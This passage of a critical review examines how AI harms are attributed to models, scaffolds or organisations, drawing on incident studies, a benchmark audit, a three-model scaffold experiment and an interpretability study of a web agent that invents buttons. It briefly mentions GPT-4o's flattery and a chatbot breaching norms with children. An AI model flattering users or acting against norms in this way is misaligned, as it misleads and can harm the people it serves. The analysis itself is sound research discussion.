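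When a harm requires two failures, recording only one as the cause hides the other. Suppose 100 harms each require a model error and a careless check, and the coders always choose the check because it came later. Their table would show 100 organisational failures and no model failures, although a model without those errors would have prevented every harm.

The categories also place some causes outside the model that may be inside it. "Violating norms" covers My AI's failure whether Snap gave it the user's age, in which case a better model could have changed the subject, or didn't, in which case the fault was in the scaffold. A chatbot may also seem misleadingly human because of its training, as with GPT-4o's flattery, or because a company told it to play a character. Moving the 146 incidents of over-reliance to the model's row would raise its total to 342. Moving the 398 violations of norms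 as well would raise it to 740, more than half of all the incidents. Moving all of them would surely be wrong, but the published counts don't show how many to move.

Even a correct classification of an incident may not show where to fix the problem. In one incident, students at a Spanish school used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. Jiao and colleagues classify this as malicious use, but they recommend restricting what such apps can generate, which could mean changing the model.

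Two coders independently classified a random sample of 150 incidents. Their agreement on failures was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Researchers usually want at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and about 0.67 for tentative ones. Many of the disagreements were about whether an incident violated a norm or a regulation, or whether a use was improper or malicious. Each pair falls within a single row of the table, so the four totals may be more reliable than the score suggests.

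A more serious problem is that the coders depended on what journalists, lawyers and regulators had reported. A reporter can discover that a company kept children's voice recordings after their parents asked it to delete them, but can rarely discover how a model's weights contributed to a harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a model that learned from biased human ratings. An investigator would need more than public information to find out whether the raters' instructions caused the bias. Failures inside the model may therefore be missing from the record because nobody outside the company could see them.

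News reports also favour sudden, alarming events, so Jiao and colleagues expect them to undercount slow harms, such as a child's growing dependence on a chatbot. The collection can't show how often similar systems did no harm. Jiao and colleagues rightly describe their results as associations and avoid claims about causes, though their phrase "overwhelmingly sociotechnical" could be read as a stronger claim.

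### Other ways of counting

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, studied 499 incidents involving AI that generates text, images, audio or video, and recorded every failure that applied to each incident. They found 301 with failures in how people used the system, 118 with failures in development, 112 with failures in design and 9 with failures in how the developer released it. These figures add up to more than 499 because some incidents had more than one kind of failure. When lawyers submitted false information from a chatbot to a court, for instance, the researchers recorded both that the chatbot invented the information and that the lawyers failed to check it, and judged that the harm required both.

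Use is the largest category here too, but the two studies are hard to compare. Li and colleagues left out the OECD's monitor because software selects its entries, while Jiao and colleagues took 86% of their incidents from it. Li and colleagues also have a category for failing to comply with "contextual norms", but they count it under development rather than use. It mainly covers systems that didn't meet their users' expectations, for example by producing gibberish.

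The results also depend on who was harmed. Most victims, such as people whose faces appeared in deepfakes, had never used the system, and they were usually harmed by how someone else used it. People who did use the system were most often harmed by failures in its development, especially those that led it to invent facts. Studying only chatbot users would therefore give a very different impression of where failures occur.

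By contrast, a third scheme, the AI Incident Database's classification by main cause, lists AI for 699 incidents (71%), humans for 281 and something else for 8. It attributes a harm to AI if the harm arises from the system's own decisions or actions, such as generating harmful content, so My AI's conversations would presumably count. Like the 15%, the 71% does not measure how much model internals contribute, because a system's action may depend on its instructions as well as its weights.

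Engineers who run a system can often trace a failure more precisely than the press can. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) sorted 150 incidents from open-source projects and companies, all with a documented root cause, by the part of the system where the failure began. Of these, 38 began in retrieval, which finds documents for a language model to use, and 31 in generation, where the model writes. The rest began in outside tools (29), in the software that coordinates the steps (28) or where data passed between components (24).

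At one company, a scheduled job rebuilt the document index with a new embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that software can find similar passages. Users' questions still went through the old embedding model. The average similarity between questions and retrieved documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41, and for nine days the language model wrote fluent answers based on irrelevant documents. The failure came from using the two embedding models together, not from a fault in either one.

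Paul and Nandy's study doesn't show that four fifths of all AI failures begin outside the language model, because it included only systems with at least two interacting AI components, which favours failures between components. It also excluded organisational failures, so its categories don't cover the careless decisions that dominate the children's study. These counts are useful for finding problems that deserve attention, but the totals depend heavily on what the researchers set out to count.

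### The same instructions in three models

An experiment can show what would have happened with a different model or scaffold, which counts of past incidents can't. Vishwarupe and colleagues ran one after examining what existing tests measure.

In an audit of 16 benchmarks, two trained coders scored each one 0, 1 or 2 on eight aspects of how a system deals with its users, such as whether it keeps track of what someone has said. None of the benchmarks measured whether an answer helps the user check it, for example by stating its assumptions or citing evidence. Only one received even partial credit for measuring whether users can steer how the model reaches its answer. Using data from real conversations doesn't necessarily make a benchmark better at measuring these aspects. WildBench draws on more than a million conversations but scores only a single response.

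The first result depends on a strict reading. One coder gave the HELM benchmark partial credit for its measures of explanation, but the other thought these measures served researchers rather than users, and the final score was zero. The audit also covers only benchmarks that Vishwarupe and colleagues selected. It shows that developers may know little about an important part of a system's behaviour, but not that this has harmed anyone.

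The experiment tested three models with four scaffolds, each a different set of instructions in the system prompt. Every model received the same 15 medical, legal and technical questions under each scaffold, which produced 180 transcripts. Twelve of the questions left out information that the model needed. Two raters scored the transcripts without knowing which instructions the model had received. The table shows the average score, on a scale from 0 to 2, for helping the user check the answers to those twelve questions.

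| Instructions | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Ask for missing details first | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Propose a plan and wait for approval | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| State uncertainty and assumptions, and suggest checks | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The last set of instructions brought Claude to the maximum score on every question, left GPT-4o where it was and, if anything, made Llama worse. If the model and the scaffold each made a fixed contribution, the score would be a sum:

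score = a(M) + b(S)

Replacing the plain instructions with the last set changed the models' scores by +1.58, 0 and −0.75, so the scaffold's effect depends on the model. The models' ranking also depends on the scaffold, since Llama scored highest as a plain chatbot and Claude scored highest under the last set.

This suggests that neither the weights alone nor the scaffold alone explains the behaviour. But as with the two clinics, the instructions are part of the model's input, so a researcher could still examine the activations to look for why only Claude acts on those instructions.

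The evidence is also thin. Each figure in the table rests on twelve transcripts, and the differences between Llama's scores could be due to chance (p = 0.06). The raters scored only three of the eight aspects, and no real users took part. Vishwarupe and colleagues call GPT-4o "saturated", although it scored only 0.33 out of 2. In a separate, illustrative conversation, GPT-4o does state its confidence and assumptions when told to, so its flat scores may depend on the questions or the exact wording of the instructions. But Claude's change is too large and consistent to dismiss, and a contrast between two models is enough to show an interaction.

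### Why a web agent invents buttons

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tested whether interpretability could explain such behaviour in realistic use. They studied a web agent, a language model that does tasks by clicking and typing on websites. Such agents sometimes try to use buttons or search boxes that don't exist. In one task, the agent had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a car dealer, and tried to type into a search box that wasn't among the available actions.

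The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model with public weights. At each step, it received a list of the actions possible on a live web page and had to choose one. Of the 2,071 actions it took over 300 tasks, 32.6% weren't on the list for that step.

A probe on the model's activations could often predict an invented action before the model had written anything, scoring 0.80 where guessing scores 0.5. Steering the model along a probe's direction corrected up to 85% of the invented actions but turned 7% of the valid ones into invented ones. At those rates, steering would reduce the number of invented actions in every 1,000 from 326 to about 96, and nearly half of those 96 would be new mistakes caused by the steering.

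Steering with the direction for invented actions lost much of its effect when the researchers changed the list of actions from JSON, a common data format, to a numbered list. The direction seems to have captured something about the format of the list as well as the mistake. By contrast, Karvonen and Marks's directions for race and gender kept working on résumés and company texts that the two hadn't used to find those directions.

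Aghzal and colleagues had less success finding which parts of the model were responsible. The best of many combinations of attention heads and layers corrected only 8.9% of the invented actions. Amplifying a single layer's output could make the model fail, but the model then produced meaningless strings rather than plausible names like "Search", which it usually invented. A pretrained sparse autoencoder, the type of tool used to find GPT-4o's toxic persona, gave no clear features for this behaviour.

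Some of the difficulty came from the task. Patching works best with two runs that differ in one respect. When the researchers removed the agent's chosen action from the list, it invented one only 38% of the time, and its later steps diverged so much that the two runs were no longer comparable. They also scrambled the model's representation of the list to test whether its choice depended on the list. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same element before and could recover it from its history, so the source of its decisions varied between steps.

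They conclude that current tools can detect and steer an agent's decision but can't explain how the agent makes it. They do offer a partial explanation in ordinary terms. The model often settles on a plan that doesn't suit the website, such as searching a site that has no search box, and then names the element the plan requires. The same plan would work on a site with a search box, so explaining the failure requires a fact about the page as well as one about the model.

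This result comes from one small model and one kind of mistake, so it doesn't show that the methods would fail on larger models or other agents. The company running the agent also wouldn't need a probe to catch this mistake. An action counts as invented if it isn't on the list, so a few lines of code in the scaffold could reject every invented action before the agent tried it, though the agent might still fail to find the car.

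### From institutional pressures to harms

The web-agent study starts from a finished model and doesn't ask what shaped its training. Sarkar and Faik (2026), in *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, propose a way to trace an organisation's reasons through its decisions about a model to the harms that might follow. An institutional logic is a shared idea of what counts as a sensible and legitimate decision. A company following a market logic might justify a choice by its profit, for example, while a profession would appeal to expertise. The method has five steps:

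1. Identify the logics behind decisions about the model, using documents, interviews or observation.
2. Check whether a secondary logic, such as ethics, really guides decisions or only appears in the organisation's public language.
3. Ask how the system could change the field where people use it, such as higher education.
4. Examine how the organisation responds to outside pressure, for example from regulators or affected groups.
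5. Match the logics to their typical risks and harms, and judge which harms the actual deployment makes likely or prevents.

In the fifth step, a state logic carries a risk of surveillance, which can violate people's privacy. A market logic carries a risk of market failure, which can lead to lost opportunities or insecure work.

This proposal comes closest to joining evidence from inside and outside the model, because it lists the points where an organisation's choices enter training, including who rates the model's answers, what instructions the raters receive and which principles the model should follow. OpenAI's decision to reward thumbs-up ratings was one such choice. An interpretability researcher could look for the effects of such choices in the model's activations, but Sarkar and Faik don't include that step. Their method can therefore show only that a market pressure plausibly influenced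 the people who trained the model, not that it changed the model itself.

Sarkar and Faik apply the method to an invented example, in which a public university hires a company to provide an AI tutor trained on past exchanges between students and human tutors. The university presents the tutor as a complement to human teaching, but its internal plans include savings on graduate students' work. Sarkar and Faik find both a professional logic and a market logic in this arrangement. They expect the academics on the oversight committee to help protect teaching standards, but see nothing to protect the graduate students' jobs or their claims over the data.

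These conclusions are sensible, but a reader could reach most of them from the description without the five steps. Some of the criteria are also too easy to satisfy. In the second step, for example, Sarkar and Faik treat the long contract as evidence that the university has durably combined the two logics, but a university that cared only about saving money might sign the same contract.

Sarkar and Faik say their example is only illustrative and call for a study of a real deployment. They haven't tested whether two analysts would identify the same logics in the same organisation, or whether the harms the method predicts are the ones that occur.
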